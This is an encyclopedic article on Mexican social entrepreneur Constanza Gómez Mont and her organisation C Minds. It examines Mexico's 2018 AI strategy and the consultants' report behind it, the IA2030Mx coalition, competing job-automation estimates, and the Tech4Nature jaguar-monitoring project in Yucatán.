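# Constanza Gómez Mont on Mexico's National AI Strategy and Latin American AI Policy

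## Constanza Gómez Mont and C Minds

Constanza Gómez Mont is a Mexican social entrepreneur and policy adviser. She founded and directs C Minds, a women-led organisation that works on public uses of new technology in Latin America. She is known mainly for her part in Mexico's early attempts to plan for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 C Minds and Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, wrote a report advising the Mexican government on an AI strategy. The same year C Minds helped found IA2030Mx, a coalition of public, business, academic and civil society organisations that pressed for a national AI agenda. Gómez Mont later joined the experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding global standard. Her recent work is more about climate and wildlife than AI policy.

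She argues that a country should have a public plan for AI that puts human rights and shared benefits first, and that a coalition broad enough to survive a change of government should sustain it. This argument faced a hard test early on in Mexico, where the administration that announced a strategy in March 2018 left office that December and its successor had other priorities.

### What C Minds is and who pays for it

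C Minds has changed over the years. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments, introduced Gómez Mont alongside her article *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017) as an urban development specialist who had "co-founded" an "impact innovation agency". Later profiles call her the founder. An undated internship notice from Harvard's centre for Latin American studies (DRCLAS), *C Minds*, gave the headquarters as San Francisco, with a second office in Mexico City. By 2023, when the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) was dealing with it, C Minds was a non-profit registered in Mexico.

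C Minds' founding date is uncertain. Claudia del Pozo, who ran one of its labs, told Gozain in *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI* (2022) that it had operated since 2012. IDB Lab, the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm, credited it in *LAC Nature Tech Center* (2023) with more than 13 years of experience, which would put its start in 2010 or earlier.

C Minds makes policy recommendations, runs pilot projects and trains officials. Del Pozo told Gozain that it typically wins a contract through a tender, and that when the job ends the client often comes back to design something new with it. Its money therefore comes from many sources, project by project. The Mexican and British governments commissioned the 2018 report through the UK's Prosperity Fund, an aid programme. In 2022 C Minds was running an AI governance experiment with Meta and the IDB, supported by INAI,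 then Mexico's data-protection authority. The experiment was meant to end in policy recommendations. *Constanza Gomez Mont*, published by the Washington think tank New America, also lists Microsoft, Google and Huawei among the organisations she has advised or worked with.

The largest published sums are for a regional programme on technology and biodiversity, later called NaturaTech LAC. IDB Lab's 2023 plan set a budget of US$2 million, with half coming from IDB Lab as a grant and US$500,000 each from Climate Collective and a French fund. The bank approved the programme on 13 November 2023 as two linked operations. IDB's *NaturaTech LAC* lists a total cost of US$2.5 million for one, of which the bank pays US$1.5 million. For the other, Early Warning System's *NaturaTech LAC (IADB-RG-T4321)*, an entry in a database that tracks development-bank projects, names C Minds as the client and lists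 a total cost of US$7.29 million, including US$3 million from the bank. The two sets of figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

An organisation that advises on rules for AI companies while running projects with Meta and Huawei has an interest in the outcome, and readers of its advice should know that. None of this proves that a client ever shaped a recommendation.

### Her posts

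Gómez Mont's appointments follow the same two subjects, first AI ethics and later climate. In March 2020, UNESCO set up a group to draft its Recommendation, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Its 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021. Gómez Mont describes herself as part of the drafting group in her World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*. She also sits on the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, which UNESCO launched with 17 experts in April 2023 to press for equal representation of women in the design and use of AI, according to AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023).

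Other posts are harder to date. She co-founded the Latin America Circle of an ethics initiative at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and has been a consultant to the IDB and the World Bank. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had her on a panel about AI and carbon neutrality in April 2024. ITIF's *Constanza Gómez Mont* lists her as a former chair of the World Economic Forum's council on AI for humanity and a 2024 Yale Climate Fellow. In 2025 she was among the "Impact Makers" of the UN climate conference, according to illuminem's *Constanza Gomez Mont*.

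The editors at illuminem credit Gómez Mont with pioneering "the development of Mexico's National AI Strategy", and del Pozo told Gozain that C Minds had "authored" that strategy in 2019. Both statements conflate the strategy with the 2018 report, which was advice from outside the government. The strategy was a set of five actions that the Office of the President announced in March 2018. Gómez Mont's own profile is more careful, saying that C Minds led work on a policy white paper, which then "catalyzed" the government's strategy.

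### The colleagues who shared the AI work

Two other women did much of the work for which C Minds is known in AI policy. Cristina Martínez Pinto directed its AI for Good Lab, which worked on public policy for AI. In Opinno's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, an undated interview on a consultancy's site, she describes working with federal and local authorities in Mexico on policy for problems such as pupils dropping out of school and young people getting in trouble with the law. She went on to found PIT Policy Lab, which works on technology governance in Latin America and the Caribbean, and she belongs to Women4Ethical AI too, according to the Baker Institute's *Cristina Martínez Pinto*.

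Del Pozo joined C Minds in 2016. According to the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo*, she managed the national AI agenda that IA2030Mx drew up, which was the coalition's main product. She also coordinated two "sandboxes", trials in which companies and officials test rules on real systems before the rules become binding. The one in Mexico covered making AI systems transparent and explainable, and the one in Uruguay covered privacy-enhancing technologies. In the summer of 2023, her part of C Minds became an independent think tank, the Eon Institute. Del Pozo became its director and stayed on at C Minds as a senior consultant.

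The IDB approved the biodiversity programme a few months after the Eon Institute left C Minds. C Minds continued some AI policy work, but within one year it had lost a unit that worked on AI governance and gained a multi-year environmental project.

### Why a country would want an AI strategy

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating AI. A complete strategy names the responsible bodies, the funding and the deadlines, but many omit some of these details. Governments began writing them around 2017, after machine learning had improved quickly at tasks such as image recognition and translation. Canada funded a national strategy in its March 2017 federal budget, and in July China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Once a few countries had announced strategies, others had a reason to avoid being late with their own.

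Gómez Mont set out her own reasons in a 2020 article for Apolitical, a learning site for public servants, which she wrote with Enrique Zapata, then an executive at the development bank CAF. Zapata and Gomez-Mont start from questions that companies will not settle by themselves: which data AI systems use and how biased they are, how large technology firms treat personal data across borders, and who answers for a decision made by an algorithm. They add an economic motive. AI might be worth close to 16 trillion dollars by 2030, they write, while automation could affect 9.8 million Mexican jobs, or 19% of the total, within 15 years. (The figure is for jobs "potentially" exposed to automation. It does not forecast that those jobs will disappear.)

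The article's main argument is geopolitical. Zapata and Gomez-Mont see several models forming. In parts of Asia, states control how AI is designed and deployed. North America lets companies act freely, with as little state involvement as possible. Europe is building a strong regulatory framework that the state enforces and firms large and small implement. Countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia have yet to settle on a model. They must decide whether to lead, or they will come under someone else's model, perhaps with no say in how AI changes their societies.

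This is a rough map. Canada has a publicly funded strategy, so the label of a hands-off North America really describes the United States. The choice between leading and following is also too stark, as the authors' own account of Mexico suggests. They write that the government opened a national conversation in 2017 to decide which of the international examples Mexico should *follow*. A country can also borrow a foreign rule and adapt it, which is probably the usual course for a middle-sized country.

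Del Pozo's remarks to Gozain are an example. She called the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, an excellent first approach, but objected that risk is hard to foresee and that "black-box" systems, whose workings are hard to inspect, should not face a blanket ban. The draft contained no such ban; it required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Still, she was asking which parts of a European text would work in Mexico, as a Mexican regulator would have to do.

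Only the argument's claim about voice holds up. A government that has not decided what it wants from AI will struggle to bargain over rules that others write. A written strategy may not provide that clarity, since a plan without funds or an office to carry it out does not commit anyone to act.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont seem to have seen the danger. By the time they wrote, the new administration had stopped much of the previous government's digital work, but they still offered Mexico as a "blueprint". They advise other governments to start by measuring how ready their country is and building partnerships across sectors. Governments should then involve other branches and levels of government so that momentum lasts, keep human rights and the spread of benefits at the centre, and secure both public and private funding. The advice about momentum and funding seems to draw on what Mexico had just lost.

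### From AI policy to jaguars

Gómez Mont now works mainly on AI as a tool for conservation. She founded AI for Climate, which runs field projects and helps governments, mostly in Latin America, plan their digital and environmental policies together. She also directs NaturaTech LAC, which IDB Lab and C Minds launched in 2024. It began with an award for conservation technology and announced an incubator for community projects and start-ups, a generative AI tool for nature-based solutions (measures that use ecosystems, such as restoring mangroves) and a learning programme that combines digital methods with traditional knowledge. Finance is part of the design too. IDB Lab's 2023 plan mentions biodiversity credits, which let investors pay for measured gains in nature. In an article listed by the World Economic Forum, apparently from September 2025, Gómez Mont asks whether a biodiversity week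 in Cali, Colombia, might be a turning point in paying for nature.

The best-documented project is Tech4Nature Mexico, which monitors jaguars in and around the Dzilam de Bravo State Reserve on the Yucatán Peninsula. Huawei and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), of which C Minds is a member, run the wider Tech4Nature programme. Tech4Nature (2026) lists the local partners as C Minds, the Yucatán state government, the Yucatán Polytechnic University and the community of Dzilam de Bravo. Before work began in May 2022, experts did not know whether the reserve had any jaguars, according to a company release published by AAP, *Huawei and Partners Announce First Confirmed Jaguars in Mexico's Dzilam State Reserve*.

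The project uses 26 camera traps to photograph passing animals and 60 acoustic devices to record the sounds of the forest and wetland. Huawei says researchers can learn from the recordings how climate change is affecting wildlife. The images and recordings are processed in Huawei's cloud, where AI software identifies the species. The software also helps tell individual jaguars apart, because each has a unique pattern of spots. The project also built BioScanner, an open-access platform that combines data across species, territories and institutions.

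*From data to impact* (Cervera, 2026) gives the results so far. It is an insider's account, since Regina Cervera coordinates the project at C Minds. The software has analysed more than 100,000 images and 600,000 recordings, and the team has identified over 140 species. The team recorded three individual jaguars in the first year and 16 by the fourth. The protected area grew from 69,000 to 104,000 hectares within the first two years.

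The jaguar count includes only animals the team has identified, so it does not measure the population. IUCN's *Tech4Nature in 2025* (2025) reports that the team expanded the area under continuous monitoring to 7,000 hectares in 2025 and found six jaguars it had not seen before, but a wider search will find more animals even if the population has not grown. There is stronger evidence that jaguars live in the reserve, where Cervera reports that they feed and reproduce, and that they can move along a 40-kilometre corridor, which the team confirmed in 2025.

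The larger reserve would be the project's most important result if the monitoring had caused it. Tech4Nature says the project contributed, but neither that account nor Cervera's explains how the authorities reached the decision, so the size of the contribution is unknown. There is no outside evaluation either. The figures come from the partners, and the prize the project won in May 2026 came from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association.

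Cervera argues that technology is worth only as much as the institutions and communities around it, and that what the project has built will need steady investment to last. This sounds much like Gómez Mont's view of national strategies. The project has its own platform and local monitors, but a foreign company supplies the cloud, which is the kind of dependence that worried Zapata and Gomez-Mont.

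### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

While C Minds moved towards conservation, work on Mexican AI policy continued, partly through other people. In 2024 the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), which Senator Alejandra Lagunes promoted, proposed its own agenda and worked with UNESCO (2024) on an assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI. The table shows these events alongside the careers of Gómez Mont and her colleagues.

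| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Mexico's government opens a national conversation on AI |
| March 2018 | The Office of the President announces a strategy of five actions |
| 2018 | C Minds and Oxford Insights publish their report; IA2030Mx forms |
| December 2018 | A new administration takes office; much of the government's digital work stops |
| Late 2019 | IA2030Mx starts drafting recommendations through six working groups |
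| March 2020 | UNESCO sets up the expert group on AI ethics |
| 2020 | IA2030Mx publishes its national AI agenda |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation |
| May 2022 | The jaguar project starts in Yucatán |
| April 2023 | UNESCO launches Women4Ethical AI |
| Summer 2023 | The Eon Institute separates from C Minds |
| November 2023 | The IDB approves NaturaTech LAC |
| May 2024 | ANIA presents a proposed agenda for 2024–2030 in the Senate |
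| July 2024 | UNESCO presents its readiness assessment of Mexico in the Senate |
| 2024 | IDB Lab and C Minds launch NaturaTech LAC |
| 2025 | The jaguar team confirms a 40-kilometre corridor |
| May 2026 | The jaguar project wins a GSMA award |

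## The 2018 report and the strategy the government adopted

The British Embassy in Mexico commissioned *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution* with money from the Prosperity Fund. Oxford Insights and C Minds wrote it, with contributions from Mexican officials. The OECD cites it with E. Martinho-Truswell as first author. Because the report is joint work, not every line necessarily reflects Gómez Mont's own view.

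Martínez Pinto of C Minds described the method to Malta Business Weekly. The team first mapped the main actors in government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. They then interviewed 68 experts about what was holding AI back in Mexico and where it could help, reviewed other countries' AI policies and estimated the effect of AI on Mexican jobs.

Accounts differ on how many experts took part. Zapata and Gomez-Mont refer to the perspectives of "more than 80 national experts". But García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, cite the report itself for interviews with more than sixty, which is consistent with Martínez Pinto's count of 68. So 68 is the safer figure for interviews, and the larger number may include people who contributed in other ways.

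Interviews like these are good for finding obstacles, but most people who work in AI will favour a national AI strategy, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the country wants one.

### The case for a strategy

Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that a national strategy would align the interests and funding of different sectors, make Mexico more competitive and spread knowledge of AI, with a focus on ethics and social impact. The strongest version of this argument is about coordination. A Mexican hospital that wants software to read X-rays, for example, needs scans from Mexican patients, a lawful way to share them, engineers, officials who can judge a supplier's claims and someone accountable for mistakes. Different institutions control each of these, and none has much reason to act first. Shared data is of little use without trained people, who will go abroad if they have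 nothing to work on. A plan with an office responsible for it could get the institutions to act together.

A good privacy law and a decent science budget could achieve much of this without an AI strategy, and several of the report's proposals are ordinary reforms that Mexico could have made separately. A strategy adds someone whose job is to connect them. The plan therefore depends heavily on the proposed Office for AI, since without it the other proposals would be left for other people to carry out.

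Martínez Pinto also called changes of administration, both federal and local, the main challenge to creating and sustaining a strategy. Her remedy was to have "AI champions" among public servants and legislators at every level.

### What the consultants proposed

The recommendations covered the short, medium and long term and fell into five areas. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from a research centre at George Washington University, lists the main ones.

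The first area was government. A steering group would lead the work, and an Office for AI would help departments put the strategy into practice. Both are needed because a committee that meets only occasionally can choose priorities but cannot follow up with a ministry that has missed a deadline. The consultants also wanted government to use AI in health, education, social care and its own internal work.

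For research, the 2018 report proposed a national AI centre, closer ties between universities and companies, incentives for research, changes to intellectual property law and a survey of where AI was needed. It also proposed a "data sandbox" in which researchers and industry could share data. Del Pozo later coordinated sandboxes of a different kind, in which companies and officials tried out rules.

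Under the proposals on skills, schools would teach computational thinking from the primary level, universities would teach AI outside computer science departments and offer more master's degrees and doctorates, and workers would have access to training throughout their careers. Civil servants would get official courses and certificates. Training officials would probably bring results soonest, since they decide which systems the state buys, while a child who started school in 2018 would not finish upper-secondary education until about 2030.

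The fourth area was data. The government would keep publishing open data and maintain core datasets about the country and its public services. In priority sectors, it would consider paying for shared datasets at the "precompetitive" stage, before companies compete on products. The consultants also wanted datasets that represent Mexico. A system trained mainly on foreign data may work badly on Mexican accents, medical records or Indigenous languages, and its developers may not notice.

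More data sharing makes privacy harder to protect, so the consultants asked INAI to review the rules and balance the two. OECD's *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data*, an entry in the organisation's register of AI policies, records that in 2022 INAI issued recommendations on how to meet data-protection duties when using AI. These explained existing duties and did not reform the law.

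The last area was ethics and regulation. An AI ethics council would issue guidelines and award quality marks, so that buyers who could not inspect a system would have some sign that it met a standard. Such a mark changes behaviour only if buyers look for it or the government refuses to buy products without it. The consultants also wanted a review of competition law to account for the value of data. Competition authorities have traditionally looked at prices and turnover, but a firm with modest sales can still hold data that no rival can obtain.

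### The jobs forecast

Sources differ on the period covered by the estimate that automation could affect 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give 15 years, while Martínez Pinto spoke of estimates for the next 20. Counting from 2018, the period would end in 2033 or 2038, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Neither account explains the method. The 19% refers to roughly everyone then working in Mexico, formally or informally, since 9.8 million is 19% of about 52 million.

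At about the same time, Minian and Martínez Monroy (2018) estimated in *The Impact of New Technologies on Jobs in Mexico* that 63% of jobs were at risk, a figure more than three times as high. A 2020 Bank of Mexico paper estimated that 65% of all jobs and 57% of formal ones were at risk, according to *Technological change and employment following the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic in Mexico* (Conde, Filippo and colleagues, 2025).

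Both high estimates use a method that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed at Oxford. They used detailed American data on what each occupation involves to give it a probability of automation between 0 and 1. To apply this to Mexico, researchers match the American occupations to Mexican ones and count the workers in occupations above a threshold probability, which Conde and colleagues set at 0.7. The result is an upper limit, because the method counts a whole occupation even when machines can do only some of its tasks. It also ignores whether a machine would be cheaper than the worker, which it often would not be in a country with low wages.

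The estimated share of workers at risk of automation depends heavily on the measure used. Conde and colleagues found that about 60% of Mexican workers were in high-risk occupations by the Frey-Osborne measure in early 2020, but only 17% were in occupations made up largely of routine tasks, another common indicator of automation risk.

Conde and colleagues also studied actual changes in employment. Their study appeared in the journal of the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, but the views are their own. They used Mexico's national employment survey from the first quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2022, leaving out the lockdown quarter of 2020 because its telephone data were not comparable. They compared employment in more and less automatable occupations, adjusting for workers' age, sex, education and family circumstances and for differences between states.

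Across all jobs, they found no sign that automatable occupations were falling behind. Among people in work, however, formal employment grew about two percentage points more slowly in these occupations by mid-2022. It grew faster in jobs that people could do from home. Conde and colleagues suggest that Mexico's large informal sector, where labour is cheap and technology scarce, may be reducing the overall effect.

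The study has two limits. The economists had no data on which firms had adopted new technology, so they could show only that the pattern was consistent with automation. The study's figures also stop a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

Later estimates account for the newer technology. The bank Banamex put 30% of formal jobs at high risk if companies adopt AI, with administration, retail, routine manufacturing and transport the most vulnerable, according to Mexico News Daily's *Banamex report sees 30% of formal jobs in Mexico being replaced*. The headline overstates the estimate, which covers jobs at risk rather than jobs being replaced. The figure is also closer to the 2018 forecast than it looks. Informal work accounts for almost 55% of the workforce, so 30% of formal jobs is about 14% of all jobs, before counting any informal ones at risk.

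The Mexican research group México, ¿cómo vamos? gave a lower number in August 2026. Its preliminary analysis found that 2.93 million jobs, or 4.9% of the total, had medium or high exposure to generative AI (ABC Color, *Cerca de tres millones de empleos en México tienen una exposición media*, 2026). Exposure does not mean job loss, as Petrov (2026) notes in *Nearly 3 Million Mexican Jobs Are Exposed to Generative AI*, and women are the most affected.

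Ahora Oaxaca's *Analiza la OCDE efectos de la IA generativa en el mercado laboral* attributes to the OECD an estimate of 19%, the same figure as in the 2018 report, compared with an average of 26% elsewhere. This does not confirm the 2018 forecast, because the OECD was estimating how many jobs generative AI could affect, and few people had heard of generative AI in 2018.

Estimates of the share of jobs at risk range from 5% to 65%, so a figure like this is a weak reason to adopt a strategy. A minister cannot use it to decide how much to spend or on whom. The evidence on which jobs are vulnerable is better. In *IA amenaza más a trabajos formales*, Martínez Riojas (2026) quotes specialists who warn that formal jobs are the most exposed and that people who lose them may turn to informal work, which would undo some of Mexico's progress in reducing informality. Banamex's economists also expect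 some displaced workers to move into informal work, where productivity is low and there is no social protection. A plan for this problem would need retraining and a safety net. The consultants proposed lifelong training, but DataGovHub lists no proposal on informal work.

### What the government took up

The Office of the President announced its strategy in March 2018, and Martínez Pinto dates the report's publication to June. But Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the report came first and laid the foundation for the strategy. In 2019, Contxto, a news site on Latin American technology, also wrote that the report came first.

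The government most likely used the report's findings before the consultants released the final text. One of the strategy's five actions was to open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation, so officials must have had those recommendations by March. They were also in contact with the consultants. Tec de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* describes a policy meeting that brought together C Minds, Oxford Insights, the embassy and the president's digital strategy office.

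Much of what is known about the strategy comes from people who worked on it. In its summary of Gomez-Mont and Zapata (2020), in *Mexico*, CAF calls the policy brief an account by the initiative's leaders in government and civil society. Their list of the five actions is specific enough to compare with the report:

| Proposal in the report | Action in the March 2018 strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
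| AI steering group | 1. A subcommission led by the Office of the President, with industry, civil society, academia and some local governments | Adopted in a different form |
| Survey of needs and uses | 2. The telecommunications industry chamber documents uses in industry; the government identifies its own best practices | Adopted |
| Medium- and long-term recommendations as a group | 3. Public consultation on them | Deferred |
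| No matching proposal in DataGovHub's list | 4. Support for Mexico's leadership in the OECD, the G20 and the D9 group of digital governments | Added by the government |
| A full national strategy | 5. Work with all interested parties towards an official AI policy that survives changes of administration | Deferred |
| Office for AI | None | Deferred |
| Research centre and data sandbox | None | Deferred |
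| Training for officials and in schools | None | Deferred |
| Representative datasets and revised privacy law | None | Deferred |
| Ethics council and review of competition law | None | Deferred; guidance in November 2018 did part of the council's job |

The government did not openly reject any of these proposals, so the table does not label any as "dropped". But the promised consultation covered only medium- and long-term recommendations, so any short-term proposal missing from the five actions was dropped in practice. Neither DataGovHub nor Zapata and Gomez-Mont sort the proposals by term, so their accounts do not show which proposals were short-term.

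The government adopted the report's cheap recommendations. It could set up a subcommission inside an existing interministerial body, the commission for electronic government, and leave much of the survey to an industry chamber. A research centre or a permanent office would have needed money, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention no budget or deadline for any of the five actions. The fifth action suggests that Mexico did not yet have a national AI policy. C Minds seems to have taken the same view, since at a later policy session AISIS billed Martínez Pinto's contribution as a "background paper for a *future* AI strategy in Mexico" (emphasis added).

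This was a reasonable choice for an administration with about nine months left. It could not have built a research centre by December, but a subcommission with outside members had at least some chance of lasting.

In November 2018, the subcommission, the president's digital strategy office and the ministry responsible for the civil service published general principles and an impact analysis guide for AI in the federal administration. The guide is the risk assessment tool that Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention. According to OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, the guide aims for agencies to monitor what their systems do, explain to users how the systems reach decisions, build in privacy controls from the design stage and reduce discriminatory bias in the data. It also aims for people to be able to dispute decisions that AI systems make about them.

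This last aim matters most to an ordinary citizen, and it depends on enforcement. The OECD classifies the document as self-regulation, alongside codes of conduct, and records no evaluation of it. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government's actions made it possible to build "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector. That description is generous, because the guide was voluntary and appeared in the administration's last full month.

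Some of the 2018 ideas came back years later. According to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*, the British Embassy published a new document calling for an AI agency, a sandbox, and a national strategy closely tied to the country's digital strategy. The embassy also worked on the sandbox idea with ANIA, as OECD's *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México* notes. This sandbox was meant to deal with technical, legal and ethical questions, so it was closer to a trial of rules than to the 2018 data-sharing scheme. The renewed proposals suggest that Mexico still had neither an AI agency nor a national strategy.

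### The dispute over public consultation

DataGovHub says the government did not consult the public on its AI strategy, but doesn't explain why it reached that conclusion. C Minds could reply that Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly the report was a "living document" that anyone could edit online, and that she expected it to go through many versions. It could also reply that public consultation was the third of the government's five actions.

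DataGovHub's answer also mistakes the consultants' report for Mexico's national strategy. Outside advisers have no duty to consult a whole country, and 68 interviews is a respectable effort for a report of this kind. But the government had its own strategy, and it is fair to ask whether it consulted the country on that.

The "living document" is a weak defence because an editable text attracts people who already know about it and have time to spare, and nobody has to respond to what they write. The document also came too late to influence the March strategy if the public first saw the report in June.

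The third action is a better defence, but it was only a promise to consult on later steps, made after officials had chosen the five actions. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report no responses to a government consultation and no changes resulting from one. The closest thing to wider participation was a survey by the IA2030Mx coalition, which Martínez Pinto says reached more than 1,500 respondents across every state. For the November guide, the OECD records consultation through expert groups and committees.

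Uruguay had a fuller process, which let people object to general principles for AI before officials built a strategy on them. According to García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, its digital government agency consulted the public on the principles until 22 April 2019 and spent a week analysing the comments. It then consulted the public on the strategy itself until 25 June, and took the contributions into account before approving the final document.

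By that standard, the charge against Mexico is right about the decisions of March 2018, which the government made with experts and organised groups, but too sweeping about what came afterwards, when C Minds and the coalition did try to reach more people. Consulting earlier would have taken time that the outgoing administration did not have, but it might have given the strategy some supporters outside the AI field before a new president took office in December.

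## The IA2030Mx coalition and the change of government

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president in December 2018, and his administration let the March strategy lapse. Eighteen months later, the development bank CAF published a policy brief in which Gomez-Mont and Zapata gave an account of what they called "Latin America's first AI strategy".

In their brief, Zapata and Gomez-Mont argue that a strategy can outlive the government that wrote it if enough outside institutions have a stake in it. They write that Mexico's early actions created "ownership and positive incentives in other sectors". Their reasoning seems to be that a ministry's plan is abandoned when the next minister loses interest, because nobody else has worked on it. Universities, trade associations and charities that helped write the plan will still want it after an election. They can keep meeting and have a programme ready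 for the next government that asks for one.

Government work had halted, but they cited the IA2030Mx coalition, which was "stronger than ever", as evidence that the setback should not overshadow the progress. On that basis they offered Mexico as a "blueprint".

This is an overstatement. By June 2020 the coalition had survived a change of government but the strategy had not, and an association can meet for years without affecting what any ministry does. A fairer test is whether a later government took up the plan.

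Mexico's record on the brief's five lessons is uneven. It measured its readiness before planning and built partnerships across sectors. The advice to involve other branches and levels of government looks better now than it did in 2020, because the Senate and some states kept working on AI when the federal executive did not. To keep human rights at the centre, Mexico had only the voluntary principles of November 2018. It failed on the last lesson, public and private funding. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI, found no line for AI in the federal budget. It also cites a consultancy's estimate that the share of the government's programmable spending that went to computing and communications equipment fell from 0.69% in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023.

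### How the coalition worked

Accounts of the coalition's founding differ. According to the entry *Mexican National AI Agenda* in the OECD's register of AI policies, nine institutions from all sectors founded a "citizen coalition" in 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten institutions and write that the government launched the coalition with partners from industry, civil society and academia. Their count might be higher because it includes the government.

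Who launched the coalition matters more than the number. If the government launched it, the coalition lost its main sponsor within months and kept going, which is to Gómez Mont's credit. But it would also have looked like the previous president's project, giving the new administration little reason to listen to it.

By mid-2020, more than 110 institutions were taking part in the coalition, which aimed to coordinate their efforts and speak about AI with a single voice. It ran the survey of more than 1,500 people. At the end of 2019 it began drafting recommendations in six working groups, with C Minds as chair. The groups covered ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans abroad.

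The result was the 2020 Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial, which UNESCO credits to the "collective intelligence" of more than 400 people. The coalition meant it as an action plan for government, universities, companies and civil society. The Agenda proposed using AI to make companies more competitive and reduce inequality, and laying ethical foundations to limit social and environmental risks.

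Five of the six groups match the five areas of the 2018 report, so the Agenda was largely a second, much wider round of the same work. Cybersecurity was a new emphasis. The only new group covered Mexicans abroad, presumably because so many trained people had left the country.

The five objectives the OECD entry lists for the Agenda match the five actions of March 2018 almost word for word. The coalition may have deliberately adopted the programme that the government had dropped, or whoever filled in the entry may have confused the two documents.

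In a coalition this broad, companies and human rights groups can easily agree on more training and better data, but they are less likely to agree on which uses of AI to prohibit or who pays when a system harms someone. A text that 110 institutions can support will probably contain little on either question. The coalition also had little money. The OECD entry estimates the Agenda's spending at €120,000 a year, which would not run a small government office, let alone the research centre the consultants had wanted in 2018.

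### Whether Mexico had a strategy

In June 2020 Zapata and Gomez-Mont described Mexico as one of the few countries with "an official roadmap" for AI. The OECD's register seems consistent with this, since it lists the Agenda as a national strategy dating from 2018 with the status "Active".

Gómez Mont and her co-authors were more cautious in a survey of AI in twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries from the same year, writing that Mexico's proposal "still needs to be consolidated". In 2024, UNESCO found that Mexico had neither a national digital strategy nor a national AI strategy.

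The OECD entry is weak evidence for an active strategy. It lists IA2030Mx and the economy ministry as the Agenda's developers, and "ANIA and other actors" as responsible for carrying it out. Neither IA2030Mx nor ANIA could instruct a ministry. The coalition's board reports on its own progress, and the one evaluation on record is not public.

UNESCO's finding that Mexico had no AI strategy also needs some care, because ANIA, Senator Lagunes's alliance, requested the assessment in June 2023 while preparing an agenda of its own, and so stood to gain from that result. The assessment was thorough, though. A team from the Mexican organisation Centro-i, led by Elena Estavillo, applied UNESCO's method, and more than 250 people and organisations contributed, many of them through 18 round tables. The finding is also easy to check, because a government with an AI strategy could have produced it. UNESCO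 describes the López Obrador government's National Digital Strategy for 2021–2024 as guidelines for austerity and good use of federal computer equipment, with nothing on AI.

UNESCO's account and the 2020 brief agree on the facts, and UNESCO relies on the brief for its history of the early years. But UNESCO describes what the brief calls a strategy as an initiative to draw one up, which produced a list of recommendations.

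Mexico had a strategy in March 2018, if a strategy means a published government plan. It was thin, but it may well have been the first in Latin America. Mexico did not have a working strategy in June 2020, when the brief referred to one in the present tense. The Agenda was a proposal from outside government, so it did not replace the strategy.

Later writers have also overstated what Mexico had. Flores (2025), in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, writes that Mexico created an AI agency in 2023 with a mandate to set up a national strategy. UNESCO mentions the creation of such an agency only among that year's bills. In February 2026, Ruiz (2026), a senator from the governing party, introduced a bill for a national AI law in which he still argued that a national strategy was urgent.

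### The fall from 22nd to 68th

The most quoted number in this dispute is Mexico's place in the readiness index, Oxford Insights' ranking of how prepared governments are to use AI. In 2024 a Wilson Center blog reported that Mexico had fallen from 22nd in 2018 to 68th in 2023 because it lacked a national vision and strategy.

UNESCO dates Mexico's 22nd place to the first edition, in 2017, which covered only 35 countries, all OECD members. The 2023 edition covered 193. The share of other countries ranked ahead of Mexico fell from 62% in 2017 to 35% in 2023, but only because the later edition added many poorer countries.

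The change from 22nd to 68th is a poor measure of Mexico's decline because the later ranking covered more countries. UNESCO points out that all thirteen countries that ranked below Mexico in 2017, including Chile, Poland, Portugal and Turkey, had overtaken it by 2023. Among the original 35, Mexico therefore fell from 22nd to last, unless a country that was ahead of it in 2017 had fallen even further.

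It is harder to say that the missing strategy caused the decline. One of the index's three parts scores government, partly on whether it has a strategic vision for AI, so a country without a strategy loses points by definition. Mexico scored 43.08 out of 100 on this part in 2023. It scored even lower on technology, at 39.55, which a strategy document alone would not have raised.

Oxford Insights has an interest here, since it co-wrote the 2018 report and its index gives governments higher scores for the kind of planning the report recommended. The Wilson Center post accompanied a joint project with the Eon Institute, the think tank that grew out of C Minds. Nothing suggests that anyone adjusted the ranking. The Latin American AI Index, which a Chilean centre publishes, had a similar result in 2023, giving Mexico 8.33 out of 100 for strategy against a regional average of 35.41.

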